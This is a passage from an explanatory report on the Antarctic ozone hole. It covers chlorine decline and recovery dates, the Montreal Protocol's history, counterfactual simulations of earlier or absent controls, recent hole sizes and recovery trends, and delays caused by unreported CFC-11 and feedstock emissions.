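This average explains why Antarctic chlorine peaked so late. Without any delay, the weighted total of the gases peaked at 4,248 ppt in 1995. Suppose half the air over Antarctica is 3 years old and half is 8 years old, which matches the average age of 5.5 years. The value for 2002 is then the average of the totals for 1999 and 1994, (4,185 + 4,244)/2, or about 4,215 ppt. Repeating this for other years shows that 2002 is the peak. NOAA's full calculation puts the peak in 2001 and 2002, at 4,151 ppt. Mixing air of different ages makes the peak lower and flatter, and can also make it somewhat later than the average age alone would suggest.

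Antarctic EESC had fallen to 3,583 ppt at the start of 2024. NOAA's index, which is 100 at the peak and 0 at the 1980 level, stood at 71.6 that year. These figures imply a 1980 level of about 2,150 ppt. EESC had therefore fallen only 14% from its peak, but that was 28% of the way back to the 1980 level.

Reports on the ozone hole can easily confuse the two percentages. WMO quoted Stephen Montzka of NOAA in 2025 as saying that ODS levels in the Antarctic stratosphere had fallen by about a third "relative to pre-ozone-hole levels". He gave a similar figure in 2026, according to Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026). The figure fits the index if it means that ODS levels have fallen a third of the way back to the 1980 level, not that a third of the chlorine has gone.

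### The return of chlorine and the return of ozone

The EESC return date is when chlorine and bromine are back at their 1980 level, and the ozone return date is when the ozone layer is as thick as it was in 1980. The two dates can be far apart because chlorine is only one of several influences on ozone.

| Region | Ozone returns to 1980 level | EESC returns to 1980 level |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic | About 2066 | About 2070 |
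| Arctic | About 2045 | No separate date |
| Rest of the world | About 2040 | 2066, at mid-latitudes |

The ozone dates are projections from the 2022 assessment and assume that current policies continue. The dates for Antarctic ozone and mid-latitude chlorine are both 2066 by coincidence.

Outside the polar regions, ozone should return to its 1980 level about 25 years before chlorine does, mainly because greenhouse gases slow ozone destruction. Carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone, and methane converts chlorine into a less reactive form. Models also project that a warmer climate will speed up the circulation that carries ozone from the tropics to higher latitudes. That would thicken the ozone layer at mid-latitudes but thin it in the tropics, so the global average could return to its 1980 level while ozone near the equator remains lower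 than it was.

Other factors also work against recovery. Nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming, breaks down into nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) lists further rises in nitrous oxide, methane and carbon dioxide among the main concerns for ozone this century, along with unusually severe wildfires, volcanic eruptions and more frequent rocket launches.

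Over Antarctica, a colder lower stratosphere can produce more of the clouds that free chlorine, so cooling does not bring the same benefit there. This helps explain why the ozone date there is so close to the EESC date.

The EESC dates also depend on the formula. Molecules that have released their chlorine have usually been in the stratosphere longer than the air around them, because they take time to break down. Montzka and colleagues give 2045 for mid-latitudes, using an older formula that assumes the molecules and the air are the same age. The 2022 assessment corrected for this. With the same surface concentrations, the correction makes the mid-latitude date almost 14 years later but the Antarctic date only 3.5 years later, because nearly all the gas that reaches the pole has already broken down.

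The Antarctic date also depends on the decline speeding up. EESC there fell by 26 ppt a year between 2014 and 2024. At that rate it would not reach 2,150 ppt until about 2079. Reaching it by 2070 requires an average fall of 31 ppt a year. This is plausible because banks are emptying, and a smaller E in the one-box model means a faster fall. But if emissions don't shrink as expected, the return will be delayed. Near the end of the decline, an extra 100 ppt of EESC would delay it by at least three years at either rate.

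### Committed depletion

Committed depletion is the future ozone loss that will follow from gases already in the air or already in products. New production adds to it every year. The one-box model gives a simple way to compare these sources, because a tonne of gas released at any time contributes, over all later years,

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-t/T}\,dt = T$$

tonne-years to the air. A tonne of CFC-12 that leaks from a refrigerator in 2040 will therefore do 102 tonne-years of harm, the same as a tonne released today, only later.

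**Gas already in the air** has to decay at the rates in the table of lifetimes, because there is no practical way to remove CFCs from the atmosphere. Some of its chlorine has not yet reached the polar stratosphere, so if all emissions stopped today, air arriving over Antarctica would still reflect the surface concentrations of several years ago.

People can still collect and destroy the gas in banks before it leaks. Lickley and colleagues estimate that recovering all of it could bring the ozone layer's return to health forward by about six years. About half of that gain would come from CFC-12 in refrigeration equipment and halon-1301 in fire extinguishers, which are easier to reach. Most of the remaining CFC-11 is in foam, often inside the walls of buildings, where it is difficult to collect.

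Governments and companies could still prevent future emissions from continuing production. The main example is carbon tetrachloride. The Montreal Protocol exempts its use as a feedstock, an ingredient for making other chemicals. The 2022 assessment assumed that emissions would fall from 45,000 tonnes a year in 2020 to 15,000 in 2030 and then stay there. Because the gas has an atmospheric lifetime of 30 years, constant emissions at that lower rate would keep about 450,000 tonnes in the air for as long as they continued.

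According to the 2022 assessment, ending feedstock emissions, at the rates estimated then, would return mid-latitude EESC to its 1980 level almost four years sooner. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) now expect such emissions to delay mid-latitude recovery by about seven years. If the 2022 assessment's four years and the six years from banks simply added up, mid-latitude EESC would return to its 1980 level in about 2056 instead of 2066. Most of the remaining wait would be for gas already in the air to clear.

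## How much damage did the late discovery add?

Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning in 1974 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the delay in detecting the ozone hole accounts for little of that time. Going by Halley's records, the British team could have published up to about three years earlier. For most of the thirteen years, governments had a warning about CFCs and were deciding whether to act on it. The late discovery therefore added damage only if an earlier discovery would have led to earlier controls.

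### Controls before and after the discovery

The first controls rested on theory alone. In 1974 Rowland and Molina called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant, which then caused about half of the world's ODS emissions, weighted by their power to destroy ozone. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that American consumers then boycotted the sprays, and that the household-products company SC Johnson switched to hydrocarbon propellants and advertised the change. Almost every American company had stopped using CFC propellants by the time US agencies banned non-essential uses in 1978. Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden also passed bans.

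The rest of Europe kept using CFCs in aerosols. Its aerosol industry denied that it had alternatives, although the European sprays sold in the United States contained no CFCs. In 1987 cosmetic and convenience aerosols still made up more than a third of the world's ODS use, again counted by power to destroy ozone. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2008), in the discussion version of *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, note that CFC production had begun to rise again by 1980 because of growing demand for foams and refrigerants.

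| Date | Measure | What it covered | Evidence from Antarctica at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | US aerosol ban | Non-essential CFC sprays | None |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention | Research and exchange of information; no limits | British paper submitted but not published |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | CFCs and halons | Loss confirmed, cause still in dispute |
| 1990 | London Amendment | More CFCs, methyl chloroform, carbon tetrachloride | Aircraft results published |
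| 1992 | Copenhagen Amendment | Methyl bromide and HCFCs, the shorter-lived substitutes for CFCs | Aircraft results published |

The Vienna Convention mentioned CFCs only in an annex, as one of many substances that might alter the ozone layer. Delegates signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, six days before the ER-2 made its last research flight from Chile. They had the 1986 measurements from McMurdo, but not the aircraft data that later ruled out the rival explanations.

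### Did the ozone hole lead to the treaty?

Bhartia and McPeters suggest that the hole had no direct influence on the treaty's signing in 1987, because plans to phase out the chemicals had begun before anyone reported it. They have no doubt that it later helped the public and policy makers accept the phase-out. They were members of the NASA team that mapped the hole, so they had no obvious motive to play down its importance. The dates also give their view some support, because the United Nations Environment Programme had been organising efforts to protect the atmosphere since 1975, and the Vienna Convention came two months before the British paper. In their short history of the treaty, Newman and colleagues credit the international scientific assessment of 1985 and do not mention the hole.

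Jonathan Shanklin has no doubt that the discovery helped the negotiations reach agreement, but he also names other causes, including manufacturers' willingness to make substitutes. In *The Antarctic ozone hole*, Douglass, Newman and Solomon describe a fast worldwide response to the discovery. Andersen and colleagues report that the news immediately strengthened campaigns against foam food packaging, and that 79 European and American environmental groups called in 1986 for a complete phase-out within ten years.

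Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, doubts that public pressure mattered much. He rejects the usual account, in which science became certain, the public demanded action, governments responded and industry then invented substitutes, because he thinks the historical record supports none of those steps well.

The American negotiator Richard Benedick says the proof that CFCs caused the hole came in March 1988, six months after governments signed the treaty, and that they then moved quickly to strengthen it.

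Governments could not agree on limits in March 1985 but agreed to them thirty months later. In between, the hole was reported, the new assessment came out and companies shifted their position, so the timing alone cannot show which of these mattered most. The case for the hole's influence is stronger for the later amendments, because by then the cause was clear and the first treaty had covered only two groups of chemicals. If proof of the cause persuaded governments to act, an earlier paper would have helped only if it had also led to earlier expeditions. Proof came almost three years after the British paper, so a discovery in 1982 might have led to proof by about 1985.

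### Substitutes and the companies

In 1972, two years before Molina and Rowland published, DuPont invited other CFC manufacturers to discuss the fate of the gases. Nineteen companies formed a panel that eventually paid for at least $20 million of research. But after 1974 the industry also attacked Molina and Rowland's hypothesis. Manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning it, and a trade magazine suggested that the two were Soviet agents. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners claimed until 1988 that alternatives to CFCs were unsafe or did not exist.

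The companies that bought CFCs began to support limits on them in 1986. In 1987, a group of experts convened by the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that substitute chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs. CFCs sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, so the substitutes would cost roughly $4 to $9. The group also found that capturing and reusing the existing gases would be cheaper and quicker than using substitutes.

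Customers' promises then gave the producers a market. Car makers jointly announced that they would use HFC-134a, a refrigerant without chlorine, before regulators had approved it or anyone sold it commercially. According to Andersen and colleagues, this gave chemical companies the confidence to invest well before the treaty required it. Producers also pooled money to test the substitutes for toxicity. ICI, however, was still resisting the science after the signing. Only about 15% of the former uses switched to other fluorinated chemicals. For the rest, companies adopted different technologies, such as water-based cleaning of electronics, contained the gases better, or did without them.

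Some of this could have happened sooner. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* that companies developed and tested HFC-134a in the 1970s but did not produce it commercially until after the Montreal Protocol. Stephen Andersen, an author of both accounts, helped organise many of the industry programmes and may be inclined to stress how easy the change was. Even so, the American aerosol market had switched to cheaper propellants by 1978.

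### What five years would have saved

A simple calculation shows how much of an early cut in emissions would still matter today. It is illustrative arithmetic, not a published result. Suppose that controls had begun in 1982 instead of 1987, had prevented the same amount of CFC-12 emissions in each of those five years, and had changed nothing afterwards. In the one-box model, the share of the avoided gas that would otherwise still be in the air in year Y is

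$$f(Y)=\frac{1}{5}\int_{1982}^{1987}e^{-(Y-s)/T}\,ds\approx e^{-(Y-1984.5)/T}$$

where s is the year of emission and T the atmospheric lifetime.

| Gas | Lifetime | Share left in 2026 | Share left in 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 102 years | 67% | 45% |
| CFC-11 | 52 years | 45% | 21% |

Converting these shares to tonnes requires an emissions figure, which can be estimated roughly from concentrations. CFC-12 rose from about 300 ppt in 1980 to 541 ppt in 2003, while about another 100 ppt broke down. One ppt of CFC-12 in the whole atmosphere weighs about 21,000 tonnes, so emissions must have averaged a little over 300,000 tonnes a year.

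If early controls had prevented about a third of that, or 100,000 tonnes a year, they would have prevented 500,000 tonnes in total. Without those controls, about 330,000 tonnes of it would still be in the air in 2026, and 225,000 tonnes in 2066. The 2066 amount equals about 10 ppt of CFC-12, which adds about 18 ppt to Antarctic EESC. With EESC falling by 26 to 31 ppt a year, the extra 18 ppt would delay its return to the 1980 level by seven or eight months.

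The result probably underestimates the effect of a real five-year head start. Emissions in the mid-1980s were likely above the average for 1980 to 2003, and the calculation leaves out every gas except CFC-12. It also omits gas that went into refrigerators and foams before 1987 and leaked out later. Above all, it assumes that the head start had no effect after 1987.

Suppose instead that governments had begun the whole phase-out D years earlier and then followed the same schedule. For each gas, the concentration C′ in year t would have been

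$$C'(t)=C(t+D)-\left[C(1987)-C(1987-D)\right]e^{-(t-1987+D)/T}$$

The first term is the real history shifted D years earlier. The second term subtracts the gas that would not have built up during the D years of growth, reduced by decay since then. As long as concentrations were rising before 1987, the return date is therefore more than D years earlier.

### Acting on the 1974 warning

Willi and colleagues made a much fuller calculation for controls starting in 1975. They assumed that manufacturers would use only substitutes and practices feasible at about that time. In their scenario, aerosol use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell by 97%, better servicing cut the remaining production of both gases by a quarter, and HCFC-22, which was already in production, replaced a fifth of the CFC-12 in refrigeration from 1980. Any remaining demand continued until the real treaty ended it. They tracked each year's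 production separately as it leaked from products, and left emissions of halons, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride unchanged.

In this scenario, peak EESC was about 20% lower at mid-latitudes and about 30% lower over the poles. The polar peak was roughly the same as the actual 1985 level, so the ozone hole would still have formed, but it would have been smaller and shallower. Willi and colleagues assume that a hole becomes discernible when polar EESC reaches 2,000 ppt. EESC would have fallen back to that level about 25 years earlier than they now expect.

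Acting twelve years earlier would thus have brought recovery forward by about 25 years, or roughly two years for each year of earlier action. At that rate, the three years that the British team might have saved would have brought it forward by about six years. This is a crude upper estimate, because the 1975 scenario did not simply move the real phase-out forward, and because it assumes that an earlier paper would have led to controls a full three years sooner. If the hole had no influence on when governments acted, its late discovery did not delay recovery at all. Either way, the late discovery delayed recovery far less than the failure to act on the original warning did.

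Willi and colleagues do not call that failure unreasonable. In the 1970s scientists disagreed about the hypothesis, forecasts placed noticeable losses in the middle of the 21st century, and nobody had a credible estimate of what controls would cost. Their scenario also depends on hindsight about which substitutes would work. It assumes that developing countries switch at the same time as rich ones, whereas the real treaty gave developing countries ten extra years.

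### A world without controls

Other researchers have simulated what would have happened if governments had never acted. In an early study from 1996, Michael Prather and his colleagues assumed that ODS grew by about 5 to 7% a year from 1974 and found that a tenth of the world's ozone would have been lost by 1999. They ended the simulation there because their model could not calculate how such a loss would change temperatures and winds.

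The NASA-led group used a three-dimensional model to simulate a world in which nobody had warned about CFCs in 1974 and production of CFCs and halons then grew by 3% a year, well below the earlier 12 to 17%. In the final version of the study, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) report that 17% of global ozone was lost by 2020 in the simulation and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The global average fell below 220 DU, the threshold for an ozone hole, shortly before 2040.

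In the simulation, an ozone hole had also formed over the Arctic by 2020, and the Antarctic hole lasted all year by 2030. Global ozone fell roughly in proportion to the rise in equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC). But at the height where the Antarctic ozone layer is normally densest, the spring loss was complete by 2000.

In the tropics, by contrast, ozone in the lower stratosphere declined only slowly until about 2052, then fell to almost nothing within six years. Faster upward motion had gradually cooled the air until chlorine compounds began to react on sulphate particles, much as they do over Antarctica. With less ozone to absorb sunlight, the air cooled further and the reactions sped up. By 2065, fair skin in the northern mid-latitudes would have burned in about 5 minutes instead of 15 at midday in midsummer.

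A second, simpler model gave similar ozone losses. But the main model used sea temperatures that did not respond to the warming from the extra CFCs, and it did not calculate chemistry in the lower atmosphere.

Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, added the effect of ultraviolet light on plants. They again assumed 3% annual growth in CFCs, and that plants take up carbon 3% more slowly for every 10% increase in harmful ultraviolet. In their simulation, plants and soils held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century than they would with controls. The carbon dioxide left in the air caused 0.5 to 1.0 °C of extra warming, on top of about 1.7 °C from the CFCs themselves. The assumed plant response is the weakest part of the calculation, because few experiments have tested plants under such intense ultraviolet.

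In the accepted manuscript of *The Montreal Protocol avoided a reduction in the terrestrial carbon sink*, Young's group concedes that damage to crops and other plants would probably have forced governments to act before conditions became so extreme. The group suggests modelling a delayed treaty instead, which would come closer to measuring the damage added by a late discovery.

### Was there a point of no return?

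By 1974 it was too late to prevent the ozone hole, at least with the substitutes that Willi and colleagues considered. But the ozone layer can recover, because sunlight keeps making new ozone from oxygen and the chlorine slowly leaves the air. The WMO reports that the Montreal Protocol has ended more than 99% of the production and consumption of the substances it controls.

Even the world without controls might have recovered eventually, but over a much longer time. In the NASA-led simulation, EESC reached 29.6 parts per billion by 2050, of which about 1.2 was natural. Suppose all emissions had stopped that year. For EESC to fall to 2 parts per billion, the human-made part would have had to shrink from 28.4 to 0.8, which takes

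$$t=T\ln\frac{28.4}{0.8}\approx 3.6\,T$$

That is about 190 years if all the chlorine came from CFC-11 and 360 years if it all came from CFC-12. The faster circulation in the simulation would shorten both lifetimes somewhat. The simulation did not test whether collapsed tropical ozone would return once chlorine fell back to the level at which the ozone had disappeared.

Some of the harm to people is permanent even when the ozone returns. The US Environmental Protection Agency, cited by Willi and colleagues, estimates that full implementation of the Montreal Protocol will prevent about 1.6 million skin cancer deaths in the United States alone. Nobody has calculated how many deaths a discovery three years earlier would have prevented.

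## Is the ozone hole recovering, and what has moved the expected date?

The Antarctic ozone hole is very probably recovering, but so slowly that a few years of unusual weather can hide the recovery. Chlorine in the stratosphere has fallen since about 2001, and there are signs that September ozone has risen since then. October ozone, where the British team found the loss, has not clearly improved. Factories have also released ozone-depleting gases that the Montreal Protocol bans or exempts, which makes the expected recovery date less certain.

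### A small hole in 2025 and a large one in 2026

NASA and NOAA rank ozone holes by their average area between 7 September and 13 October. NASA (2025) gave an average of 18.71 million square kilometres for 2025, and NOAA (2026) gave 25 million for 2026, about a third more. The table also includes the 2025 maximum from NASA (2025) and the 2025 South Pole minimum from Lokmat Times' *New data reveals one of the smallest ozone holes in decades* (2025).

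| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average area | 18.71 million km² | 25 million km² |
| Largest area on one day | 22.86 million km², 9 September | 27.1 million km², 18 September |
| Lowest ozone over the South Pole | 147 DU, 6 October | 105 DU, 17 October |
| Rank by average area | Fifth smallest since 1992, 14th smallest in 46 years | Seventh largest in 48 years |

The two ranks for 2025 differ because NASA and NOAA's main ranking that year counted only the years since 1992, when the Montreal Protocol began to take effect. It left out nine smaller holes that formed between 1979 and 1991, while chlorine was still building up. Starting in 1992 is a reasonable way to judge recovery, but it makes 2025 look more exceptional than the full record does. The 2026 rank uses the full record, which begins in 1979.

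The 2026 hole was wide but relatively shallow. According to CIRES, its minimum of 105 DU was above the South Pole record low of 92 DU, set in October 2006. The European Space Agency also found the hole shallow for its size, according to Fakti.bg's *The Ozone Hole over Antarctica Reached a Record Size* (2026).

Another way to compare holes is the ozone mass deficit, the mass of ozone needed to bring the entire hole back up to 220 DU. It accounts for both area and depth. In 2025 the deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to WMO.

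Weather explains most of the difference between the two years. Planetary waves, very large weather systems that rise from the lower atmosphere, disturb the polar vortex. They also drive the Brewer–Dobson circulation, which slowly carries air and ozone from the tropics towards the poles. When the waves are strong, the Antarctic stratosphere is warmer, fewer of the clouds that release chlorine form, and more ozone arrives from the tropics.

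Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues (2026) report in *Stratospheric Ozone* that wave activity in the southern hemisphere was above normal in 2025. The vortex was weaker than usual that August, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). In August and September 2026 the waves were especially weak. Amy Butler of NOAA explained that the strongest winds therefore stayed several degrees of latitude farther from the pole than usual, which enlarged the area cold enough for severe ozone loss.

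Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger with as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. The average area grew by 6.3 million square kilometres between 2025 and 2026, so one year's change in the weather had a bigger effect than the decline in chlorine and bromine since 2000.

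### How many years does a trend need?

Ozone should recover more slowly than it was lost, because chlorine is falling more slowly than it rose. Equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) over Antarctica rose by about 95 ppt a year between 1980 and 2001, and has since fallen by about 26 ppt a year. He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Antarctic ozone trends from 1979 to 2023*, found that September ozone south of 60°S fell by 4.7 to 5.9 DU a year up to 2000. If ozone responds to chlorine in the same proportion on the way back, it should now be gaining about

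$$\frac{26}{95}\times(4.7\text{ to }5.9)\approx 1.3\text{ to }1.6\ \text{DU a year}$$

This is only a rough guide, because ozone loss is not strictly proportional to chlorine, but it shows that the expected gain is small compared with the effect of the weather.

Suppose that yearly ozone values scatter randomly around a straight line, with standard deviation σ. The uncertainty in the slope after n years, expressed as a standard error, is approximately

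$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n^3}}$$

A common test asks whether the trend b is more than twice its standard error. It passes once

$$n>\left(\frac{48\,\sigma^2}{b^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

For one merged satellite record, He and colleagues give a September trend of 1.5 ± 2.3 DU a year between 2001 and 2019, where 2.3 is twice the standard error. That implies a year-to-year scatter of about 27.5 DU around the trend. With that much scatter, a gain of 1.5 DU a year takes about 25 years to pass the test of exceeding twice its standard error. A gain of 1 DU a year takes 33 years, and 0.5 DU a year takes 53. Even a recovery that went exactly as expected from 2001 would therefore have passed the test only around 2025.

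The choice of month also matters, because falling chlorine should first slow the ozone loss in September. By October the loss in the lower stratosphere is often nearly complete, and slightly less chlorine may only delay it. October values also vary with when the vortex breaks up.

### Evidence of recovery

Solomon, Ivy and colleagues (2016), in *Emergence of healing in the Antarctic ozone layer*, looked for recovery in September. They compared balloon and satellite measurements from 2000 to 2015 with a model that could separate the effects of chlorine, weather and volcanic particles. The average September hole had shrunk by more than 4 million square kilometres, and they attributed more than half of that to the decline in chlorine and bromine.

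The ozone hole of October 2015 was exceptionally large despite signs of recovery. The Chilean volcano Calbuco had erupted that April and added sulphate particles to the stratosphere. Like polar clouds, these particles help to free chlorine. A model produced a similarly large hole when it included the eruption.

This evidence still depended on one month and a fairly short record. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, borrowed a method from climate research that uses more of the data. Climate models first simulated how ozone should change, month by month and height by height, as ozone-depleting substances (ODS) declined. The resulting pattern is the "fingerprint". The team then measured how closely the observed trends matched it. In simplified form,

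$$s=\sum_{m,z}F(m,z)\,O(m,z),\qquad \text{signal-to-noise ratio}=\frac{s}{\sigma_s}$$

Here F is the expected trend in month m at height z, and O is the trend that satellites observed. The score s is high when ozone rises most in the months and at the heights where the models predict the largest gains. Natural variability can also produce a match by chance, and σₛ is the typical size of such chance scores in simulations.

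An unusually mild spring can raise total ozone as much as a fall in chlorine does, but it is much less likely to reproduce the whole pattern. The team used satellite measurements that began in 2005. The fingerprint was strongest in the record up to 2018, which let them attribute the recovery mainly to declining ODS with 95% confidence, meaning that natural variability alone would produce such a close match no more than about once in 20 cases.

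The method depends on the models being right about both the fingerprint and the size of natural variability. Wang and colleagues also found that ODS have made springtime ozone more variable, because a cold year causes much greater losses when there is plenty of chlorine for the clouds to free. This added variability makes the recovery harder to detect.

The upper stratosphere provides separate evidence because ozone near 42 km depends mainly on chlorine and temperature, and much less on the winds that dominate lower down. Researchers have found that ozone there has increased significantly, partly because greenhouse gases cool the air. However, Steinbrecht and colleagues note that recent values are at the low end of what models simulate, possibly because the chlorine levels used in the models are too low.

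### The large holes of 2020 to 2023

Large, long-lasting holes then formed for several years in a row. Kessenich, Seppälä and Rodger (2023), in *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes*, argued that these holes might be part of a longer decline in ozone. They found signs of recovery in early spring, but also found that ozone in the middle stratosphere, at the core of the October hole, had fallen by 26% since 2004. They linked this loss to changes in the air that sinks into the vortex from the mesosphere, the layer above the stratosphere.

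Martin Jucker, an atmospheric scientist at the University of New South Wales, objected that the team had left 2002 and 2019 out of its trends. In both years a sudden warming of the stratosphere had kept the hole small, and he thought including them would probably have removed the decline. He also pointed to existing explanations for the large holes, including smoke from the Australian bushfires. Leaving out extreme years is defensible when they would distort a trend, but harder to justify when the years with unusually large holes stay in.

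He and colleagues kept all the years and tried to account for the weather directly. They used multiple linear regression, which fits ozone as a sum of separate influences:

$$y(t)=a_1X_1(t)+a_2X_2(t)+\sum_k\alpha_kP_k(t)+\varepsilon(t)$$

The terms X₁ and X₂ are straight-line trends before and after the end of 2000, when chlorine over Antarctica was near its peak. Each P is a measured influence, such as the solar cycle, volcanic particles, El Niño or the strength of the Brewer–Dobson circulation, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The team used three observational records and a chemical model driven by observed weather. The table gives their trends in DU per year for the area south of 60°S.

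| | 1979–2000 | 2001–2019 | 2001–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual mean | −1.9 to −3.2 | +0.3 to +0.5 | −0.4 to about zero |
| September | −4.7 to −5.9 | About +1.5 | Near zero |
| October | About −5 to −6 | Weakly positive | About −1 |

None of the trends after 2001 is statistically significant, whether or not they include the last four years. The September gain up to 2019 is close to the rate expected from the fall in chlorine, but its uncertainty is larger than the gain itself. The October decline up to 2023 is just as uncertain.

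A few years at the end of a record strongly affect its slope. Suppose September ozone rose by 1.5 DU a year from 2001 to 2019, and was then 40 DU below that line in each of the next four years. The trend for the whole 23 years would be zero. A difference of 40 DU is large, but the minimum over the South Pole changed by 42 DU between 2025 and 2026.

The low values are real, since they appear in all four datasets. He and colleagues blame cold temperatures and an unusual circulation in 2021 and 2022, and their model produced low spring ozone when they weakened the circulation. Steinbrecht and colleagues attribute the low values in the lower stratosphere at southern mid-latitudes from 2020 to 2023 to extreme events, including the bushfires and the 2022 eruption of the underwater volcano Hunga. These explanations can all be partly right, because smoke and volcanic material affect the chemistry,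 while a weak circulation brings in less ozone and leaves the vortex colder.

Separating chemistry from weather is difficult because each affects the other. Ozone loss cools the vortex, which can make it last longer, so a regression may attribute to the circulation changes that began with chlorine. He and colleagues acknowledge that links between the influences can distort the results of such models.

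The holes of 2024 and 2025 were smaller, which counts against a steady decline in ozone, although the 2026 hole was large again. The evidence for recovery is therefore good in September and in the pattern across heights and months, but weak in October. Kessenich and colleagues' result is still a reason to watch the middle stratosphere, where a change in circulation could delay ozone's recovery even as chlorine falls.

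### CFC-11 emissions after the ban

The recovery date also depends on how much ODS people still release, which governments do not always know. CFC-11 is the clearest example. Governments had agreed to end its production by 2010, and countries reported that they had almost done so. Its atmospheric concentration should then have fallen steadily, as old foams and refrigerators released less of it each year.

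It fell at a nearly constant rate from 2002 to 2012, then about half as fast. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported the change in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. Rearranging the one-box model shows how concentrations reveal emissions:

$$E=\frac{C}{T}+\frac{dC}{dt}$$

In the mid-2000s the air contained about 250 ppt of CFC-11, and the level was falling by about 2.1 ppt a year. Because CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 52 years, emissions must have been adding about 2.7 ppt a year. By 2016 the level was about 230 ppt and falling by only 1.0 ppt a year, which implies emissions of 3.4 ppt a year. One ppt of CFC-11 weighs about 24,000 tonnes, so annual emissions had risen by roughly 17,000 tonnes. With better data and a fuller model, Montzka's group estimated the rise at 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

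The slower decline in CFC-11 could have come from new production, faster leaks from old products, or changes in atmospheric circulation that returned less CFC-free air from the stratosphere. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a new northern source. Air reaching the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii contained extra CFC-11 together with other industrial gases, and this pointed to eastern Asia. The team concluded that unreported production was the most likely explanation.

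In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) located much of the source. They used frequent measurements from Gosan, on a South Korean island, and Hateruma, on a Japanese one. When the wind carried a pulse of CFC-11 to either station, they used a weather model to trace where the air had come from. Emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. Manufacturers had probably used the gas to make insulating foam.

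In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) found that world emissions soon fell, dropping by 18,000 tonnes in a single year to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, similar to the 2008–2012 average. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Western and colleagues (2021) found that emissions there were about 10,000 tonnes a year lower than in 2014–2017, and back to their earlier level. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, as one would expect if production had stopped first and foam containing CFC-11 had continued to leak.

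The emissions began to rise in about 2012 or 2013, five to six years before anyone published the finding, and tracing the main source took another year. Part of that delay was hard to avoid, because atmospheric circulation could have caused one or two years of slower decline. Emissions returned to normal about a year after the first paper. Park's group suggested that early reporting and action by Chinese industry and government had prevented a substantial delay in recovery.

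Some of the extra gas is still held in foams and other products. Montzka's group estimated that unreported production had added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to this bank. If all of that escaped and none broke down, it would add about 11 to 90 ppt to Antarctic EESC. With EESC falling by 26 ppt a year, this would delay the return to the 1980 level by about five months to three and a half years. The real delay should be shorter, since much of the gas will break down before EESC reaches that level.

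Continued emissions would have delayed recovery more. According to the 2018 international assessment, if CFC-11 emissions stayed at their 2002–2016 average, EESC would return to its 1980 level about 7 years later at mid-latitudes and 20 years later over the poles.

### Leaks from legal feedstocks

Companies can still legally make large amounts of ozone-depleting substances (ODS) as feedstocks for products such as plastics and newer refrigerants. Governments exempted this use because the process should convert nearly all of the ODS into other chemicals. Forecasts assumed that only about 0.5% would escape.

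Reimann and colleagues, in their 2026 study of continuing industrial emissions, put the leakage at about 3.6%, roughly seven times the earlier figure of 0.5%. At that rate, a chemical industry that used 1 million tonnes of feedstock would release 36,000 tonnes instead of 5,000. Feedstock use also grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, an average of about 4% a year. Leakage had mattered little when feedstock use was small, but this growth made it important.

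The study estimated that these emissions would delay the recovery of mid-latitude EESC by about seven years, with a range of six to eleven. The estimate does not apply to Antarctic ozone, although the 2022 assessment gave 2066 as the recovery date for both. The seven years cannot simply be added to the mid-latitude date, because the 2022 projection already included some feedstock emissions.

Unlike in the CFC-11 episode, most of the producers responsible for feedstock leaks are not breaking any rule. Exposing them will not reduce emissions unless companies contain the gases better or governments narrow the exemption. But most of these emissions have not happened yet, so governments and companies can still prevent much of the delay.

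### Why the date is now the 2070s

In November 2025, NASA and NOAA expected the Antarctic ozone hole to recover around the late 2060s, according to Axios. A year later, reports on their 2026 findings put the recovery in the 2070s. The Pulse of NH attributed the estimate to researchers, and Fakti.bg said it depended on countries continuing to follow the rules. Neither explained why the date had changed. The large hole of 2026 is unlikely to be the reason, because the scientists blamed it on the weather, and one year's weather has little effect on long-term chlorine levels.

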